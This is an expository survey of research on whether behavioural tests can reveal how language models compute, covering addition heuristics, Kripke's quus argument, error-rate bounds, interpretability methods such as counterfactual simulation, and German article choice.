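The same order of strategies appeared in OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints, which learned from natural text without the added sentences. When comparing country areas, models of all four sizes relied first on frequency and then on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept relying on position. The 13-billion model began to rely on area after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Much of this would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The 13-billion model got 66.7% of comparisons right at its first public checkpoint, when it relied on frequency, and 68.2%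 after a trillion tokens.

Chan and colleagues gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each in a "larger" and a "smaller" version. At the first checkpoint, name frequency dominated the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more common name is usually wrong in the "smaller" versions, so partial knowledge of the answers can't explain why the model preferred it. This is good evidence that the model used the heuristic, but only the experiments on small models changed the training data and so tested what causes the heuristic.

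### What the regression can't see

The regression is a black-box test, although it also needs counts from the training data. It allows for a mixture of strategies, unlike a test that sets one mechanism against another, and estimates how much each strategy contributes at each point in training. Asking each question in both orders also directly checks whether position affects the answer. When asked who was born more recently, the largest OLMo-2 model at an early checkpoint chose the person named second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. At the end of the main training stage, it chose the larger country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs.

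A regression can detect only the strategies that researchers include in it. Chan and colleagues tried more than 30 features, including population and economic output, and kept the three that fitted best. The regression would miss a strategy they hadn't thought of, or the strategy's effect would show up under a correlated feature.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same weights. One model might add up evidence from frequency and area for every pair, while another uses area for countries whose areas it has learned well and frequency for the rest. In both cases, frequency and area would get positive weights. The weight on area would also rise whether a model compares stored areas, stores a ranking, or has learned which countries usually win comparisons. The regression can therefore show that choices have come to follow the true values, but not how the model makes those choices.

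### Sums learned from the left

Each digit of the answer to an addition problem is a separate skill. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a network with about 10 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, and tracked its accuracy on each digit. It learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the ones. We would expect a person learning long addition to master the ones first. The order stayed the same when the network wrote its answers backward, starting with the ones.

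Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much a single input digit helps predict a digit of the total. If one of the numbers starts with 9, a large total is more likely, so the network can improve its guess at the thousands digit right away. Knowing that one of them ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other three last digits are random. The hundreds digit becomes easier to predict once the network has learned the thousands digit. For example, if the total lies between 1,000 and 1,999, a number starting with 9 makes a high hundreds digit more likely.

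To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network learned none of the other digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random answers might have disrupted training in general, so in another run they kept the correct answers but didn't train the network to predict the thousands digit. The error rate on the other three digits still stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

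So the network didn't learn long addition column by column. The order of learning doesn't show how the trained network adds, because it doesn't have to compute the digits in the order it learned them, and Zhao and colleagues didn't examine its internals.

The left-to-right order persisted in networks with 20 and 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained model trained further on sums. Training on written steps changed the order but didn't produce the one that long addition suggests. Neither of the two formats for the steps followed long addition, though. The fuller one rewrote 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 as 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19) = 2219, with the hundreds first and no written carries.

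Half-learned skills can interfere with each other. A network that Zhao and colleagues trained to sort four numbers sometimes wrote numbers that weren't in the list, joining the beginning of one listed number to the end of another. It did this more often when the last digits of two similar numbers were in the opposite order from their hundreds digits, as in 6589 and 6682 (6.63% of lists), than when they were in the same order, as in 6582 and 6689 (3.61%). Comparing digits from the left settles both pairs at the hundreds digit, before reaching the last digit, so a noisy version of that procedure wouldn't explain the difference.

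### A thousandth of a larger training run

How much task data does a general-purpose model need? In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model on 210 billion tokens, replacing 0.09% of them with 500,000 synthetic school math problems. Each problem took at most ten steps of arithmetic modulo 23. The table compares the retrained model's accuracy on new problems with the original model's. Random guessing would score 4.3%.

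| Steps needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the added problems | 99.6% | 72.9% | 51.5% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Original model | 39.2% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

A tiny share of the data made a very large difference on short problems. Bordt and Pawelczyk also report a small but statistically significant gain on problems longer than any of the added ones. Assuming the model guesses whenever it can't solve a problem, it solved about 3% of the eleven-step problems and 2% of the twelve-step ones. Unlike in Barman and colleagues' addition experiments, accuracy didn't collapse just past the trained length, but it was already close to chance at ten steps.

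Independent errors at each step don't explain the decline within the trained range either. With guesses removed, the model solved 49% of five-step problems. If errors were independent, it would solve about 24% of ten-step problems, but it solved about 5%. The model could still be using a general procedure, because longer problems may also make it harder to find the right order of steps.

The same problems barely helped a model with 179 million parameters, even on one-step questions. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer a reason. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in an artificial task, modular addition, at controlled rates. Only the larger models grokked the task, and only when it appeared at the higher rates. Huang and colleagues argue that in a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite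 what it learned from a rare task before the task appears again. They also trained models to compare items in an invented order, keeping the total number of examples fixed but spacing the batches further apart. The models learned less when the gaps were long, as this account predicts. To learn a rule, a model may therefore need examples that recur often enough for its size, as well as enough examples in total.

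### Easy problems in reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes out solutions, and training makes those with a correct final answer more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when this training produces a step-by-step procedure. In the paper's main task, a model sees a starting point and the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, and must name the end of the chain that contains that point. The problem is easy when the starting point is near the end of its chain.

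Easy problems matter because the reward on long problems hardly changes when the model gets better, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes each step correctly with probability 0.6, and after any wrong step reaches either end with equal probability. It then answers correctly 80% of the time when it starts one step from the end, and 50.02% of the time when it starts 15 steps away. If practice raises the probability per step to 0.7, accuracy rises to 85% on the short problem and 50.24% on the long one.

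Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forward. If a fixed share c of the problems start close to the end, the network learns to move forward from any starting point, with an error of at most ε per step.

training time = O(n² / (cε²)), where n is the length of the chain

If every problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

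Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on systems of equations and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. After training only on problems that hard, it got 52.9% right. With a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15, it got 96.2%, and with a mixture of 1 to 10, which contained nothing as hard as the test, it got 91.6%. Easy problems also helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, but very easy problems alone weren't enough.

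A general procedure would let the model succeed at difficulty 15 after training up to 10, as it did, though a longer test might still find a limit. An AI model examined 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a simpler version with a single chain of equations, and found that 98% traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward. Correct solutions are the most likely to follow a sound method, so incorrect ones would better test whether the model follows this procedure on every problem.

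## Can behavior alone ever settle how a model computes?

A model trained on problems up to difficulty 10 may succeed at 15 and still fail at 30. A test at 30 would not show whether it succeeds at 60, and no finite list of tests covers every problem. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke based an argument about what people mean by "plus" on a similar gap.

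Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus.

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If the skeptic is right, the answer that fits the person's earlier usage is 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* goes through the argument in detail. In outline:

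1. The person has added only a finite number of pairs.
2. All their answers so far fit addition, but they also fit quus and infinitely many other functions.
3. If the person meant addition, some fact about them must make this so, and it must determine that 125 is the answer they ought to give.
4. No fact about the person does this.
5. So there is no fact about what the person meant by "plus".

The argument depends mostly on step 4, where Kripke examines ten candidate facts. For example, the person might say that to add is to put two heaps of marbles together and count them. The skeptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which matches counting in every case so far. Kripke doesn't accept the conclusion that nobody means anything. He proposes that we can say what people mean when their usage agrees with their community's.

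A researcher who tests a language model needs only the first two steps. The skeptic grants the person perfect memory and calculation and asks what makes one meaning the right one, while the researcher has the more ordinary problem of finding out what the model will answer. Asking a model for 68 + 57 is an easy way to check whether it computes quus. Quus differs from addition on 67.5% of pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so three random sums from that range would expose it about 97% of the time. But whatever the largest number tested, another version of quus starts to differ from addition just above it.

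Barman and colleagues applied Kripke's argument to the evaluation of language models in October 2026, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. They conclude that success on those data, or on any finite set of new problems, does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. This follows from the first two steps. Their further claim that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite usage does not follow, since people also learn addition from finitely many examples. Kripke's argument is equally compatible with a model that adds correctly at every length and with one that, like theirs, collapses just past its training lengths.

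One recommended approach is to test whether a model can form a general function and apply it. In one test, a model reads a word problem about selling eggs and writes a formula for the answer, such as (a − b − c)d. It then uses its formula on a second problem with the same structure but different numbers. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B solved the second problems about equally often when asked directly (90.2% and 91.6%), but using their formulas they solved 72.0% and 86.9%. The test separates finding a formula from calculating with it. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems, then calculated 181 of the answers correctly with ordinary numbers and 90 with the most demanding ones. However, a noisy algorithm would also do worse on harder numbers, and the 191 problems are still a finite sample of the model's behavior.

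### Dispositions, simplicity and learning in the limit

One reply to Kripke's skeptic appeals to dispositions, which are tendencies that show only under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, on this view, a person means addition by "plus" if they would give the sum of any two numbers, including numbers nobody has asked about.

The skeptic answers that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and that quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a dispute over this answer. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star although it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would still be the same glass there, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers.

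The reply from dispositions works better for a language model, up to a point. With random sampling off, the model's weights determine its answer to every sum that fits within its input limit, so there is a fact about what it would say. But a researcher who knows this still doesn't know what the untested answers are.

Dispositions also make it hard to say what counts as a mistake. The invented ensemble is disposed to answer 217 + 416 with 643. If its dispositions define its function, 643 is the correct value of some unusual function, not an error in addition. Jared Warren proposes that someone means addition if, under normal conditions, the ratio of their wrong answers to right ones tends toward zero as they answer more questions. By that standard, a noisy algorithm that keeps getting 1% of sums wrong would not count as adding.

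A second reply is that addition is the simpler hypothesis, since quus needs an extra clause. Critics object that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which account of their past behavior is simplest. This objection matters less for a language model, because a researcher is an outsider drawing an inference. But a function that is simple for people need not be the one that training is likely to produce. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits may need extra machinery to find the 21st digit, so a method that stops at 20 could be simpler for the network. Simplicity affects the odds a researcher assigns before a test, and if those odds are wrong, tests on which both functions give the same answer won't correct them, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

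Formal learning theory, which studies methods that reach the truth as evidence accumulates, offers a third reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses a similar puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, but each is also "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to addition if a model can only be computing addition or quus with some threshold. A researcher who tests larger and larger numbers can assume addition until the model gives a wrong answer, then switch to the quus that fits. This method always ends with the right function after at most one change of mind. A researcher who always expects failure just above the largest number tested will never settle on addition, even if the model adds perfectly. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* likewise finds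 that efficient methods project "green" rather than "grue".

So there is a reason to assume addition that doesn't depend on calling quus strange. However, the researcher can never tell that the search is over, and the same analysis can favor "grue" if it starts from a different set of possibilities. Barman and colleagues object that learning in the limit assumes that words keep their meanings as the numbers grow, which the skeptic disputes. That objection is weak when applied to a model whose weights stay fixed during testing. The delay is a bigger problem, because an accountant may have to choose a model before the search reaches the right answer.

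### What 3,000 correct answers establish

Statistics gives a definite answer for a fixed set of inputs, such as the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If a model fails on a share p of these pairs, it passes n random tests with probability

P(no failure) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 3,000, this probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. A researcher who sees no failures in 3,000 random tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows about 810 failing pairs.

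The pairs a model gets wrong could have something in common. For example, 801 of the pairs add up to exactly 1,000, and many of these sums carry through every column. A model that got all 801 wrong and everything else right would still pass the 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. A business that used this model to add the two parts of a split payment of 1,000 would get a wrong total every time. The bound applies to pairs drawn the way the researcher drew them, and other users may need different pairs.

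It also provides no evidence about four-digit numbers, because the sample contained none. Testing can't easily show that the model makes no errors even on three-digit numbers. If the model failed on only one pair, a researcher would have to test 769,500 different pairs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Too many sums to store

Random tests can nevertheless almost completely rule out one mechanism, looking up every answer in a stored list. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque imagines a person in a room who can't add but has a book that, in one version, lists the answer to every possible question. For sums of twenty ten-digit numbers, the book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. For sums of just two ten-digit numbers, it would still need 10²⁰ entries.

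A language model couldn't store that table either. Even if a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store each sum in a single bit, it would have room for only about one sum in six million. If it answers even a few random ten-digit sums correctly, it almost certainly isn't looking them up.

Levesque contrasts the impossible book with a pamphlet-sized one that contains a table of single-digit sums and a procedure for using it. Someone who memorized the pamphlet would be able to add. Levesque asks whether a compact book could give the right sums in some more devious way, and answers that any procedure deserves to be called addition if it takes the numbers apart and works for numbers of every length, or is easily adapted to do so. That may be right, but a test on ten-digit sums can't show that a procedure works at every length.

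Compact sets of heuristics can also pass such a test. The repaired ensemble for three-digit numbers covers 810,000 sums with 8,281 rough sums, 100 last-digit rules and 31 corrections. It would not scale to ten digits because the list of rough sums would become enormous, but other sets of rules would scale.

One set of rules for adding two ten-digit numbers has a table for each of the ten columns that gives the last digit of the sum of each pair of digits. These tables have 1,000 entries in all. Another 40 rules decide whether to add a carry. One rule adds it if the next column to the right totals 10 or more. Another adds it if the next column totals 9 and the one after that totals 10 or more. The rules continue this way but look no further than five columns to the right, and if none applies, there is no carry. The whole set has 1,040 rules for about 8 × 10¹⁹ sums.

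These rules fail only when a carry must pass through at least five columns that total 9, which happens in about one random sum in 45,000. They would pass all of 3,000 random tests about 93% of the time. But a researcher who suspected such rules could expose them with one sum, 7,777,777,778 + 2,222,222,222.

### Same answers, different mechanisms

Kripke's problem concerns which function a person or model computes. Even if a researcher knew a model's answer to every input, the mechanism might still be unclear, because different mechanisms can compute the same function. An exact example from He and colleagues compares two small systems, one with four units that feed back into each other and one in which signals pass along a chain in one direction. Two steps after receiving an input, both systems give each possible output with the same probability, so no number of tests of that output can tell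 them apart. By recording one internal unit, a researcher can reach odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials.

He and his colleagues then worked out when experiments can certify a claim about a mechanism. This depends on how well the available experiments distinguish the actual mechanism, θ, from every mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false.

D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ · KLₐ(θ, θ′)

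KLₐ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of θ over θ′ from one trial of experiment a, and wₐ is the share of trials that use this experiment. The researcher chooses the best mix of experiments, and D* is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to exclude. A claim can be certified exactly when D* is above zero. If α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim, then a method that is sure to certify the true one needs on average

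number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

If a researcher uses only three-digit sums to test the claim that a model adds by a general algorithm, D* is zero, because the repaired ensemble would make the claim false but gives exactly the same answers as long addition. Testing four-digit sums too would rule out that ensemble, but not a larger one that also covers them. The same is true for any finite set of sums, unless the researcher has another reason to rule out the larger ensemble. The storage argument is a reason to rule out a lookup table, but not the 1,040 rules.

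Behavior can rule out a mechanism much more easily than it can identify one. For example, one wrong answer proves that a model doesn't carry out long addition perfectly. Behavior can identify the mechanism a model uses only if researchers have already excluded every other mechanism that would give the same answers.

### Two circuits, one algorithm?

All 30 of He and colleagues' odd-or-even networks scored 100%, but their smallest circuits ranged from two to four units. To find these circuits, the researchers ran a network on two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the activity of some units from one run to the other, and let the network continue. They counted a set of units as sufficient if the output then followed the beginning that the copied activity came from more than 90% of the time.

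They did the same with attention heads in six versions of GPT-2 small, an early language model. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five differed from each other only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The researchers copied the output of some heads from a prompt where the answer was "John" and checked whether the model switched to "John". The table shows how often the best pair of heads caused the switch, and how many of the 14 most influential heads it took to reach each threshold.

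| Model | Accuracy | Best pair | Heads for 90% | Heads for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

These differences don't show that some of the models use heuristics and others an algorithm. Some of the differences depend on the threshold, since the five seed models all need two heads at 90% but two or three at 95%. In all five, the best pair combines a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. The heads have different numbers within their layers, but the numbering is arbitrary, so the five pairs could be doing the same two jobs in the same order.

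The odd-or-even networks could likewise share an algorithm. Each could keep a running result and flip it whenever it reads a one, differing only in whether it stores that result in two, three or four units. Circuits of the same size don't show that two networks use the same algorithm either, and He and colleagues cite earlier work that found different algorithms in networks trained the same way. To tell whether two networks share an algorithm, researchers have to find out what the components compute, as well as how many there are.

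### When the mechanism doesn't matter

If two mechanisms give the same answer to every input a user will ever enter, no behavioral test on those inputs can distinguish them, but the user doesn't need to tell them apart. For an accountant whose invoices contain only three-digit amounts, the repaired ensemble is as good as long addition.

The accountant can also put an upper bound on the model's error rate without knowing how it adds. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 sums drawn at random from the firm's invoices, its error rate on such invoices is below about 0.1%, with the same 95% confidence as before. This holds whether the model uses a heuristic ensemble, a noisy algorithm or something else, as long as future invoices resemble the ones sampled.

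The guarantee no longer holds once the firm starts to bill larger amounts. Knowing the mechanism would then help the accountant predict what happens, but a new sample that includes the larger amounts would give a new bound without determining the mechanism.

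## What does looking inside add to behavioral tests?

A new sample of invoices would give the accountant a new bound on the error rate, but someone would first have to work out the correct totals. Looking inside the model would be worth the trouble if it showed which answers to distrust without an answer key. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether it can, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict which of the model's answers were right on five tasks:

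- Names: as in He and colleagues' prompts about Mary and John, the model must give the name that appears only once.
- Prices: the model must say whether a price lies between two limits.
- Cities: the model must name a city's country.
- Multiple choice: the model answers exam questions from 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: the prompt tells the model to pretend it doesn't know the books, so it must not name the one a passage comes from.

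Each task had an ordinary version and two shifted ones, in which the researchers changed something irrelevant to the answer, such as the currency sign or the wording. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

One rival method was the confidence score, the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Another was an ordinary probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states when it gives right and wrong answers. Researchers often place such probes at the last token of the prompt, whatever the task.

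### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a mechanism that earlier research has already found. In the names task, the model works out whether the name that appears only once came first or second. Suppose a new prompt mentions Mary and John and then says that John decided to give a book to someone. The method has four steps:

1. Use prompts that the model answers correctly to find the part of its internal state that holds this position.
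2. Run the model on the new prompt and save that part. It should hold "first", for Mary.
3. Insert it while the model processes a prompt it is known to get right, such as one about Anna and Paul whose answer is Paul.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Anna", the first name, and repeat this with other prompts.

If the model rarely gives the expected name, the new prompt probably didn't trigger the usual mechanism, and the model's answer to it is suspect. The expected position can be taken from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it. But in this task, anyone who can read the position from the prompt already knows the right name, so only taking it from the model's answer would help a user without an answer key.

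The researchers measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each task, the table shows the ordinary result before the arrow and the result on one shifted version after it.

| Task | What changed | Confidence score | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
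|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Prices | Currency sign | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Cities | Solved examples all from Suriname | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Multiple choice | Extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter | Wording of the request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

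Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 shifted versions. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods, which seems to mean about 0.14 on this scale. The ordinary probe also did better when the researchers moved it to the place where the model stores the position. With Chinese names, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.81.

The city task shows most clearly why this matters. When the solved examples in the prompt all came from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and its confidence scored 0.90 as a guide to whether its answers were correct. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72% and confidence scored only 0.69, so confidence was a worse guide when errors were more common. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.93 in both cases.

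It had no advantage on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest this is because law and algebra questions share only their format, so the known mechanism covers only a small part of what the model does. With longer Harry Potter passages, one version of the confidence score also outperformed it, 0.93 to 0.86.

The method assumes that a model that consistently answers correctly must have a systematic solution. The repaired ensemble is a counterexample if "systematic" means a general algorithm, since it adds all three-digit numbers without one. But the method can work even if the model has no general algorithm, because it needs only an intermediate result that the correct answers share, such as the ensemble's rough sum.

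For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that the usual mechanism gives the right answer on a new input. The original ensemble has a rough sum of 640 for both 216 + 416 and 217 + 416. That rough sum would have its normal effect if inserted into another problem, yet the ensemble's answer to 217 + 416 is wrong. Huang and colleagues similarly report that some early parts of the internal state strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. This is probably because the model computes those parts easily whether or not its final answer is right.

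Counterfactual simulation also has to run the model on an input before it can judge the answer. It could flag individual invoice totals, but it wouldn't tell the accountant in advance which kinds of invoice the model will get wrong. A method with a good AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 4% of 1,000 totals are wrong, and a method flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It would flag 32 wrong totals and 96 right ones.

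Newer studies find a smaller or less consistent advantage for internal signals. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which covers 11 models, reports that internal probes beat output-based measures on questions designed around common misconceptions but tied with them on standard questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of internal activity scored about the same as calibrated confidence (0.59 versus 0.62). Neither result contradicts Huang and colleagues, whose method uses a known mechanism as well as internal activity. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) is closer to their approach because it intervenes in the model. On average, right answers withstood larger internal disturbances than wrong ones, but how well this difference separated right from wrong answers varied by model and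 task.

### Four accounts of addition

Counterfactual simulation needs a mechanism that researchers agree on, but they have proposed several for addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by both its size and its position on several circles, and they call this representation a helix.

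state for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The researchers fit the matrix C to each model. For 36 + 59, the two numbers sit at positions 6 and 9 on the circle with a period of 10. Adding the rotations gives 15, which is the same position as 5. The circle with a period of 100 gives 95. This resembles the method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network, but here the periods suit decimal numbers.

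To test the account, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then inserted the helix approximation of the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the model's actual internal state raised it by 8.34, and inserting a general-purpose compression of the same size as the helix raised it by 6.13. The general compression did better than the helix on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the helix doesn't capture everything. GPT-J also represents numbers differently once they reach 100, so a method that works for two-digit numbers may not work for three-digit ones.

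*Modular Arithmetic* describes separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. While a model computed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are separate, the answer should become 573. These swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. When the inserted activity came from a sum with a carry, usually only the targeted digit changed, which suggests the model handles carries elsewhere. In Llama-3-8B, the three groups together included about 60% of the neurons in each layer, so they are much less selective than the 1.5% of neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic account.

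In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) traced when information becomes readable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Simple classifiers could first identify the form of the problem, then the carries and the total (by about layer 19 of 32), and then each digit of the answer (after layer 28). The correct answer usually became the leading candidate only near the end. The classifiers for the total only had to tell apart ten neighboring sums, such as 500 to 509, which differ in their last digit. This may explain why the total became readable before its individual digits.

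*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail the parallel paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

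The model also uses the last-digit rule outside ordinary sums. The rule was active when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number and a founding date around 1960 imply 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the rule for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. So the model can apply a rule in different contexts even if the rule covers only certain digits.

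These accounts mostly describe different aspects of addition. The helix describes how the model encodes numbers, the digit groups describe which neurons produce which part of the answer, Yan's stages describe when information becomes readable, and the parallel paths describe how partial results combine. One neuron could fit several of these descriptions. For example, the digit-group study found a neuron in the units group that responds to even answers. That neuron is also a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, and it could be reading the circle with a period of 2.

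The two studies differ on carries. Yan could read the carry from Llama's internal state almost perfectly, while the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku reach 95 without any carrying step. Both could be true of one model, because information about a carry may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could remove the information that Yan's classifiers read and see whether the tens digit becomes one too low. It is also possible that Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku add differently.

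These studies mostly explain correct answers, so we can't yet learn much from them about failures. Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened only on sums that the models got right, and the models in *Modular Arithmetic* answered at least 98.5% of its sums correctly. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they describe their examples as successes from that group.

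### What the model says about its method

Asking a model how it reached an answer is the easiest test of its mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, which could have been true if the conversation had led it to add differently than it does when given the sum alone. Lindsey and colleagues checked this by tracing the answer "95" in that conversation, and found that the model used the same features as it did for the sum alone.

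This is only one sum in one model. But a model that learned to explain sums from people's explanations would probably mention carrying whether it used long addition or parallel paths, so its explanation is almost no evidence of which method it used.

A model's stated confidence carries some information, but not much. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals across 30 models and 10 tasks and found only a weak match on individual questions. Stated confidence can still help once someone has checked it against known answers.

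### Grammar without a grammatical rule?

Correct output also may not show how a model handles grammar. The German word for "the" depends on a noun's gender and case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence.

| Case | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative | der | das | die |
| Accusative | den | das | die |
| Dative | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive | des | des | der |

Language models get many points of grammar almost perfectly right, but this doesn't show whether they choose the German article "der" by gender and case or by its links to particular words nearby. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, investigated this using gradients, which show how each of a model's weights would have to change to make another word more probable. They took one pair of entries at a time from the table of German articles by gender and case, and learned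 a small change to the weights that swaps one article for the other. They trained each change to leave the remaining entries unchanged.

The changes affected other entries anyway. For example, one change turned the feminine genitive "der" into the accusative "die". In GermanBERT, it raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive, as intended, but also by 0.66 points for masculine nouns in the nominative. A grammatical rule wouldn't explain the second increase, because masculine singular nouns never take "die". On text without articles, the probability rose by 0.18 points.

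Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Among changes that swapped the same two words in different grammatical settings, the largest overlap averaged 75% to 90%, depending on the pair of words, compared with 38.9% in a control group whose changes involved different words. The researchers conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. An association that covers many nouns would count here as a heuristic rather than pure memorization.

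The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that chose articles by a perfect rule would still have to write "der" after choosing it, and could use the same weights to do so in every setting. Changing those weights would then affect other entries in the table too. The probability shifts were mostly under one percentage point, partly because the researchers kept the changes small to avoid damaging the models. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters. Some effects also followed the grammar, and the largest model showed less spillover. The results count against a purely rule-based account, but they don't show how much of the models' grammar depends on associations.

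Researchers could add to this evidence with a behavioral test that introduces an invented noun with "der" as the subject of a sentence, then checks whether the model uses "dem" with it in the dative. The model couldn't have memorized that noun's articles, but it could still rely on associations with the other words in the sentence.

### The level at which people use a model

Cherep and colleagues argue for using behavioral tests to study AI agents. They accept that examining a system's internals can support strong causal claims about it, but argue that those claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across tasks and environments. Behavioral tests describe what a system does in a situation, which is also what its users need to know. An accountant who uses a model through a company's website can run these tests without access to the model's weights.

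A behavioral test can also reveal differences that don't show up in a score, without anyone looking inside the system. Cherep and colleagues cite work on simulated robots in which a simple repeating controller was competitive with learned controllers on standard walking tests. When researchers disturbed the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse, while the simple one kept working because it used no sensors.

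Researchers who study a model's internals also use its behavior to check their results. Huang and colleagues judged their method by whether it predicted which answers would be right and which wrong, and Lindsey and colleagues consider an intervention's effect on the model's output the most important check on their explanations. Researchers can also use internal findings to choose which behavior to test, as they did for facts that a model may store separately in each direction.

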